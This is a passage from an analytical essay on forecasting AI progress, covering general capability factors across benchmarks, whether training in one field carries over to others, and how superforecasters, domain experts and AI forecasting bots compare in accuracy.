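The forecasts for 2026 seem to underestimate the effect of better models. Forecasters had good reason to move closer to the 2025 result, but that result came from only four successes, and wrong advice that newer models no longer give had held some participants back. If better advice lets many more people start the cloning task correctly, the main limit will be virus production, where 18% of the group with models succeeded in 2025. A total of 10% or more in a new trial would not be surprising. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran only from 6% to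 7.5%, a narrow range for a group whose last forecast was off by about 20 percentage points.

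## Whether progress in one field carries over to others

In the biology trial, high scores on written tests did not carry over to results at the laboratory bench. Scores on tests that run entirely on a computer correlate with each other much more closely. A model that is good at mathematics is usually also good at programming, science questions and office work, and one general factor accounts for 79% of the variation in scores on 12 benchmarks. Forecasters can therefore learn a lot from this factor alone, but if they misjudge it, they will probably be wrong about many fields in the same direction. The factor is a poor guide to which skills will combine, because results are mixed when researchers train a model in one field and test it in another.

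### One number for many tests

The usual way to look for a general factor is principal component analysis. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put all the columns on the same scale. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. This sum is the first principal component. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component would capture this share of the variation in *k* benchmarks:

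share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With 12 unrelated benchmarks the share is a twelfth, or 8%. With perfectly correlated ones it is 100%.

The 79% comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which used scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. In that data, 96 model versions had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79. The formula gives 81% for that correlation, close to the 79.4% that Zhu measured.

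The share of variation that the first component captures depends on which tests are included. Epoch AI's earlier *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it captured only about half. The benchmarks in that analysis were more varied and included video questions and a factory-building game, which probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

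Epoch AI publishes a general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model one number and fits each benchmark with an S-shaped curve that converts that number into an expected score. A model might have an expected score of 50% on a hard benchmark and 80% on an easier one. Because the curves link easy and hard tests, the index can compare models released years apart, even if the newer ones score nearly 100% on the older tests. The method doesn't use dates, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced it, found that estimated capability had risen in a straight line over time, a trend that is easy to extrapolate.

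### Why a correlation doesn't prove transfer

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for AI to improve in many fields at once. In what it calls a "deep" world, a single ability drives every score, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. The scores would look the same in either world, so the scores alone don't show whether progress in one field carries over to others.

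Benchmark scores move together partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studied 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component captured 90% of the variation, but 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time. In a similar analysis by Zhu, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop.

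Release dates therefore don't seem to fully explain the general factor. But companies with more money and computing power may train their models harder in every field, which would produce the same pattern even if progress in one field didn't carry over to others.

The "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's title is a second, much weaker component. Claude models scored better on agent tasks than their general level implied, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its lead there had not carried over to mathematics, which Epoch AI took as slight evidence for the contingent view. Those models were released in 2024 and 2025, however, and by November 2026 Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the improvement in mathematics came from training aimed at it.

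### When errors point the same way

Suppose someone forecasts progress in five fields, and each forecast has an error of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The typical error of the average, as a fraction of a single error, is

√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of fields and ρ is the correlation between errors. The table gives the result for five fields. The last two columns assume that the errors follow a bell curve.

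| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Chance that all five errors point the same way | Chance that five abilities all arrive, if each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 6% | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 58% | 7% |

At a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes little of the error. Even with 100 fields, the error is still 0.90 times that of a single field.

The last column matters most for combinations. If a new ability needs five parts, each with a 20% chance of arriving this year, multiplying the chances as if they were independent gives about 1 in 3,000. If the same general progress drives all five, the chance is about 1 in 14. A forecaster who multiplies could be right about each part's chance and still be far too confident that the combination won't happen.

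The 0.8 is only an illustration, because correlated scores don't necessarily mean correlated forecasting errors. A forecaster who already expects all scores to rise will be wrong only about departures from the trend. Krakauer's data come closer to measuring those departures. After he removed the time trend, the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71, which would make the typical error of the average 0.88. But the 0.71 is based on all 19 models, and most forecasts are about the best one.

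Past forecasts give mixed evidence on whether errors are correlated across fields. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasts were too low on reading, general knowledge and mathematics. In the 2025 contest, the median forecasts were too low on two benchmarks, nearly exact on two and too high on one. Two contests are too few to estimate a correlation, but they suggest that errors are most similar across fields when the pace of general progress changes.

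### Training in one field and testing in another

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only on mathematics and measured how its scores in other fields changed. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a programming test from 29.7% to 40.6%, and on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%. When they instead trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to math problems, its programming score fell to 21.9%.

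In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same base model and added Gemma, a Google model of similar size. They trained both models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
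| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| Tool use | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The same training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effect on Gemma. This may be partly because Gemma gained only two points in mathematics, so it had less improvement to carry over.

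The two studies also report different scores for Qwen before training. On the planning test, Huan and colleagues measured 10.7% before training and 65.4% afterwards, a gain of 55 points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54.3% and 66.1%, a gain of 12 points. The final scores nearly match, so most of the larger gain probably reflects how each team prompted or scored the untrained model. A base model that answers in the wrong format can score poorly until almost any training teaches it the right one. Huan and colleagues' figures for transfer may therefore be too high.

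Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixed results by how training changes a model's strategies. Strategies that worked in mathematics become more common in every field, which helps where they also work and hurts where the model needs one that it now rarely tries. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of items, while the trained model used a faster search method in 11 of its 16 answers.

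Training can change how much a model gains from a scaffold such as repeated attempts. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, training raised Qwen's success rate with one attempt from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 27 of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved 25. The gains from training and repeated attempts partly overlapped, so a forecaster who added their separate effects would expect too much. The two worked better together on BoxNet, a puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved in one attempt. Training raised the success rate there from 4% to 10% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

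Fields also differ in how much they gain from training in other fields. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models separately in six fields. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training came from another field. Scores in logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables rose much less unless the model trained on that kind of task. The team suggests that mathematics, programming and science are common in models' initial training text, so later training mostly brings out knowledge the models already have. On one logic puzzle, three small models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics and science scored 1% or less, compared with 39% for a model of the same size trained on all six fields.

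In one test, harder training data made transfer from mathematics to programming worse. Training only on difficult mathematics problems, rather than on a mixture of difficulties, raised the score on a mathematics contest by 6.3 points but lowered the score on an easy programming test by 9.2 points.

Other experiments also had mixed results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports negligible gains outside mathematics, and worse results on logic puzzles in larger models. *ROSS* (2026), which used a newer Qwen model, reports that a second round of training on the model's own mathematics solutions improved every other skill it tested, though tool use rose only from 44.1% to 45.6%. In *Gym-V* (2026), which tests models that work from images, training on a broad range of tasks carried over to new ones, while narrow training could teach a habit that was wrong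 for other tasks.

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. Companies train their best models in many fields at once, an approach the evidence on broad training favours, but they rarely publish tests that would show how much training in each field helps in the others.

### Robots

Robots give a cleaner test of transfer because researchers can see which machine supplied which skill. In 2023 Google DeepMind and laboratories at 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a project called Open X-Embodiment. They trained one model on the collection, starting from a system that had already learned from text and images on the web, and tested it on a Google robot with tasks that appeared only in a smaller arm's recordings. The model succeeded about three times as often as a version trained without the pooled data. It lost much of that gain when the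 team left out the smaller arm's recordings, so much of the added skill had come from that arm. A smaller model did no better with the pooled data on robots that already had plenty of their own, so transfer also depended on model size.

Systems released in 2025 extended this approach. The company Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on web data, recordings from other robots and about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, then had it tidy rooms in homes that were not in its training data. With Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind showed a humanoid robot doing tasks for which the training data came only from a two-armed tabletop robot.

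Coding agents can also pass on experience as written notes, without retraining. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) tested this with a coding agent for robot tasks. On 12 tasks, the agent received notes from a similar task in one condition and from a mismatched task in another. If both kinds of notes help equally, the agent has learned general good practice rather than transferred a particular skill.

### Uneven progress

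Scores that rise together can still be at very different levels. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves its models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, the agents would complete it about 20% of the time. The average of the two rates, 52%, would greatly overstate their chance of success.

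If one general ability drives both rates, the gap between them is a delay whose length a forecaster can estimate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On the S-curves that capability indexes use, the distance between two success rates is the difference in their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The rise from 23% to 46% is a distance of 1.05 and took seven months. The gap from 25% to 79% is a distance of 2.42, which would take about 16 months to close at that pace. The estimate is rough, since staff choose which tasks to give to agents and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Human help also complicates the comparison, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

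The same fields tend to be hard for every model. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that average scores for three leading models ranged from 80.1% in marketing and sales to 95.0% in business and government relations. The disciplines ranked in almost the same order for all three models. A forecaster who knows how far a field usually is above or below the general level can adjust for it.

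Some gaps in performance come from the form of the input. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then tested models on a puzzle that involves searching boxes for hidden tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 when given only pictures and 0.99 when also given a text description of the same information. A general score based mostly on written tests would not have revealed this weakness, or how easily adding text could remove it.

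### Tracking the general level and the exceptions

A general score improves forecasts of most individual benchmarks, and it gave Pimpale and colleagues their most accurate method. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work and predicted its scores from the others. A single average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, so most of the predictive accuracy came from the single average. The extra factors helped only in the simpler statistical models, which fitted best.

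The index helps much less with a new combination of fields, because it contains only tests that already exist. A new technique may also help some fields and not others. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, and the share stayed above 90% when he added models to the data one at a time. Still, an index would average out this kind of change. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models and concluded that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the results best. In their data, making models larger could improve results on one benchmark while worsening them on another.

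Another drawback of combining so many tests, Fithian points out, is that a score has no meaning outside the index. Unlike a time horizon of ten hours, an index of 150 doesn't describe work that a person could do.

People looking for combinations may learn most from tasks where a model falls far short of its general level. OpenAI's researchers noticed such a gap on ARC-AGI-3, where changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The gap alone can't show whether the missing part is a tool, a setting or a skill that needs years of work. In the biology trial, part of the gap came from the physical work itself, which no change of settings would have fixed.

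## Generalist and specialist forecasters compared

A general score for AI models shows past progress, but forecasters still have to judge whether the trend will continue. Superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records, have often judged this differently from AI specialists. In the largest comparison, the two groups were almost equally accurate across all subjects, but superforecasters gave the AI results that happened less than half as much probability as domain experts did, and both groups underestimated AI progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts, and on some questions they expected slightly faster progress.

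### Foxes, hedgehogs and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly regarded analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next, which made it hard to say what "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. On average the experts did about as well as someone who gave every possible answer the same chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends.

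Using a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas. The foxes' forecasts were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts about their own field, perhaps because knowing more helped them defend their theory. If the same is true of technology, people with broad knowledge might be better than specialists at foreseeing breakthroughs that combine fields.

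From 2011 Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that the name doesn't show that they are a separate kind of person, because any group has a top 2%. But they stayed accurate in later years, when people who had merely been lucky would have fallen back towards the average.

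According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded and updated their forecasts more. They also benefited from training in probability and from working in teams. A model that included these factors had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it explained about 41% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters.

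The project also combined people's forecasts cleverly. If 60 people each say 70% and have partly different reasons, the evidence they hold between them probably justifies more than 70%. The project therefore pushed its averages towards 0 or 1. A common formula for this is

*p′* = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *p* is the average and *a* is a number above 1. With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. If the event happens, the Brier penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.02. If it doesn't, the penalty rises from 0.49 to 0.71.

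### The 30% claim

People often say that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by Leech and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb, traced this claim to a study that doesn't support it. The study compared a prediction market for analysts with many methods of combining forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The most accurate method used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records and relevant knowledge, and moved the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The researchers chose this method after seeing the results, although several others were about as accurate.

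Much of the volunteers' advantage came from the way their forecasts were combined. They did about as well as the analysts when they traded on their own prediction market, and a plain average of their forecasts did notably worse. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their expertise. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for governments, noted that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

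In their review, Leech and Yagudin had no doubt that good forecasters beat the general public, and little doubt that they beat simple models, but found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Leech and Yagudin also suggested, with 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in complex fields such as machine learning.

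### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute began a tournament that would test this suggestion. Its report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes how 169 superforecasters and domain experts worked through four stages over four months. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

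Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that generalist and specialist forecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the same as the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

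The AI questions were the exception. Averaged over four outcomes, including the Olympiad gold medal, superforecasters had given what happened a probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. On each question, the experts' probability was 2.2 to 3.7 times as high. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts if the questions were independent. But faster general progress raised all four results, so together they may be little stronger evidence than a single question on which the experts' probability was two to four times as high.

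Superforecasters were closer to the result on climate technology, which both groups expected to advance much faster than it did:

| Measure for 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts. This made their forecasts more accurate where progress was slow and less accurate where it was fast, so the results don't show that either group understood technology better in general.

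In both groups, the average forecaster was less accurate than either a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

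### Mistakes about the ingredients

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament participants' forecasts about the inputs to AI progress with the default assumptions in a model by Epoch AI. The second row of the table shows algorithmic progress, meaning how much more developers learn to do each year with the same amount of computing power.

| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Epoch AI |
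|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.6–4.5 times |

These two kinds of growth multiply. The top of the superforecasters' ranges implies that effective training computation grows about 1.8-fold a year, or 17-fold in five years. The bottom of Epoch AI's ranges implies about 2.2-fold a year, or 48-fold in five years. The experts' highest figures imply 2.0-fold a year, which is also below Epoch AI's lowest.

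If Epoch AI's ranges are about right, these misses came from underestimating the individual parts rather than from combining them wrongly. Multiplying the forecasters' figures correctly would still have produced a forecast that was far too low.

### AI researchers on their own field

Knowing a lot about AI hasn't reliably made people good at forecasting it. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded two surveys in which Katja Grace had asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach the same 32 milestones. By 2023, the forecasts of the 352 researchers who answered in 2016 looked excellent, with median dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six.

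The researchers who answered in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none arrived later. Some had already been reached before the survey. The judges credited a poker program with reaching one in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 was that it would be reached in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, though the median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years.

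Alexander suspects that respondents pick a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something hard but plausible, regardless of the year. The forecast for the median milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. That is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same distance. The survey also asked about each milestone separately, but a single general model reached five of them at once. Researchers who treated essay writing and question answering as separate problems had no reason to expect this.

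### The monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as mapping what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI, and why. The panel has 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

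In the first three rounds, superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of forecasts. They expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. The later gap, where there was one, sometimes went the other way:

| Survey | Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Driverless share of US rideshare trips, end of 2030 | 20% | 8% |
| 2025 | Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 25% | 45% |
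| Spring 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |
| Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that artificial general intelligence exists | 2050 | 2047 |

The superforecasters had also revised their views more. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is a level 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating from people who answered both times rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, and hardly moved among the public. Frequent updating was one of the habits that distinguished the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, and it may have helped here.

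The type of expert seems to matter very little. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of expert groups on each question about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. Economists and computer scientists therefore made similar forecasts. This is some evidence against the idea that specialists forecast better because they know how AI works, since most economists know far less about that than computer scientists do.

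Both groups still underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. The top quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030, so the median doesn't show how widely forecasters disagreed.

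A reader's comment gives context for this jump. The test had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven points. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, but between them they had solved three different ones, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. A forecaster who had looked at the models' combined results, not only the best single score, would have expected more from the next model, though probably not 33%.

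### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, published his own results beside other people's.

| Question | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours (range about 5 to 9) | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
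| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, so models were more than three years ahead of that forecast. His figure for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's 33%, perhaps because the site keeps adding new problem sets. In October he thought that the time-horizon forecast was on track and that the revenue forecast might prove too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

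Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about AI progress, with AI experts somewhat better. He considers only the heads of AI companies too optimistic, and suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. The ranking fits the earlier tournament, but these questions cover only 18 months, and progress was unusually fast for nearly all of that time. The ranking might reverse in a slower period.

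Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. If task lengths had doubled every seven months and then began to double every four, the old trend would give a 5-fold increase after 16 months and the new one 16-fold. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 9-fold, little more than half the increase if the new trend holds. This was a reasonable forecast for someone who thought both trends equally likely. He also says that he gave too little weight to a further speed-up.

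He also misread curves. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he instinctively treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. The table shows what happens to a score that rises from 2% to 4% in its first year. The last column assumes that the underlying ability improves steadily and that the score follows an S-shaped curve, as many capability indexes do.

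| Year | Adding two points a year | Doubling every year | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 42% |

The scores on these paths are almost the same for the first two or three years, but they differ by more than 50 points by year five.

Both explanations concern the speed of a single trend rather than a combination, and Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected for both at the end of 2025. His misses therefore look more like the effect of general progress than his earlier argument about four drivers might suggest.

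Among people who follow AI closely, views about its long-term future have made little difference to the accuracy of short-term forecasts. In the 2025 contest, 73% of participants reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Epoch AI found that those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well on that year's questions as those who expected it later.

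### Why generalists fell short on AI

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to calculate one. If something has happened *s* times in *n* attempts, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). AI had solved no Millennium Prize problem in the 25 years from 2001 to 2025, so the rule gives 1/27, or about 4%, for 2026. Most forecasters gave similar odds before the first solution, equivalent to 2% to 10% a year.

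The rule treats every year the same, so it doesn't account for the fact that models in 2026 could do far more mathematics than models in 2020. A forecaster can choose a better set of past cases, such as how often AI systems went from matching good students to matching professionals within a few years, but there are few such cases and it isn't obvious which count. Go is one, and people disagree about what it shows.

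Judgement improved Metaculus users' forecasts less on AI questions than on others. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions that compared their forecasts with Laplace's rule. The users beat the rule by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88, about 30% less, on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may have been harder, and 56 is a small sample.

Superforecasters also succeeded partly because they knew about politics. They could be generalists and still be well informed about an election, but in 2022 many had little reason to follow AI closely. They had fewer chances to practise on AI questions, because clear ones take a lot of work to write. Sempere, the forecaster from Samotsvety, describes one remedy, which is to ask several overlapping questions about a vague idea and combine the answers into an index. But this takes more work, and forecasters can find it dull to answer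 many similar questions.

Cautious forecasts are more accurate when enthusiasm runs ahead of results. Superforecasters gave the lowest estimates for the biology trial, and the result was lower still. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives examples from finance. Before the US central bank's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters were certain that it would cut interest rates, while markets put the chance in the low 90s. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, markets shifted towards expecting no more rate rises, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts. The superforecasters were right both times, but Good Judgment sells their predictions and chose the examples. For the 2025 rate cut, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.006.

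### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Some evidence suggests that fast-moving fields favour specialists, although it concerns researchers rather than forecasters. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, studied 6,358 theoretical mathematicians outside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had kept much of its mathematicians' work from the outside world. When that work became available after 1989, the subfields in which Soviet mathematicians had been strong suddenly had many new results to build on, while others had few.

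The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet colleague told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

Teodoridis and colleagues measured breadth by the share of a mathematician's papers in each of 33 subfields:

breadth = 1 − √(sum of the squared shares)

Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0, and someone who split their papers evenly between two scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.29. The study classed people who scored 0 as specialists and those who scored above 0.29 as generalists. It then compared how much each group published before and after 1989, weighting each paper by one plus its number of citations.

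In subfields with little new Soviet work, specialists' output fell by 22% relative to generalists'. In the subfields that changed most, the corresponding factor was 83% higher, so specialists' output rose by about 43% relative to generalists' (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43). The result also held in Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians had moved, so competition with them for jobs doesn't explain it.

Teodoridis and colleagues propose that specialists in a slow-moving field run out of new ways to combine familiar ideas, so people who can borrow from other fields do better. In a fast-moving field, they argue, the most useful new ideas appear inside the field, and specialists understand them first. Computer Go in 2015 looks like a fast-moving field, because its researchers could already see what neural networks added.

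However, the study's generalists were professional mathematicians who worked in more than one subfield, and they would count as specialists in a forecasting tournament. Someone with no background in a field is further from the new work than any of them, so the study may be better evidence about which experts to ask than about whether to ask experts.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now forecast too, usually as language models with added software for doing research. Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced ForecastBench to test them. The first models did about as well as untrained people and much worse than superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human scores came from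 2024, and Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts.

Metaculus compares bots with a fresh team of ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 contest, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions, and Metaculus picked the ten bots to compare with them by their results on the other questions. That guards against simply selecting the luckiest bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

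| Contest | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

Skilled forecasters also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. Earlier in 2026, a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) admits having doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. By contrast, Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who simply extended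 the lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would overtake them in 2026 or 2027. Their success depended on picking the right graph, because extending the Metaculus scores in mid-2025 would have shown the bots falling further behind.

AI systems that forecast ordinary questions well have not been good at forecasting AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in summer 2026 both thought a solution to a Millennium Prize problem that year was very unlikely. Claude was even more doubtful than people that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved soon. The Metaculus date of 2035 implies a chance of a little under 1% in any given 40 days, if the chance is constant, while Claude had given 0.05%.

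AI forecasters probably share the human error partly because they rely on the same material. Good Judgment notes that when the Forecasting Research Institute showed GPT-4.5 the prices on prediction markets, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. An AI system that looks up human forecasts will pick up their mistakes about AI. A language model also learns from text written before it was trained, so most of what it has read about AI describes systems weaker than itself. Nobody seems to have measured how much either effect matters.

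Some experts don't think the forecasting errors need explaining. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and a few surprises caused by the same general speed-up are little more evidence of bad forecasting than a single surprise. This argument gets weaker each year that forecasts err in the same direction.

Combinations are also difficult because they require conditional forecasts, such as the chance that AI will design useful experiments if it first becomes reliable at planning them. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but they expect gradual improvement. However, for a modest price, an AI system could forecast each of the 1,024 possible combinations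 of ten developments that may or may not happen, which no panel of people would agree to do.

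## Attempts to predict the combinations themselves

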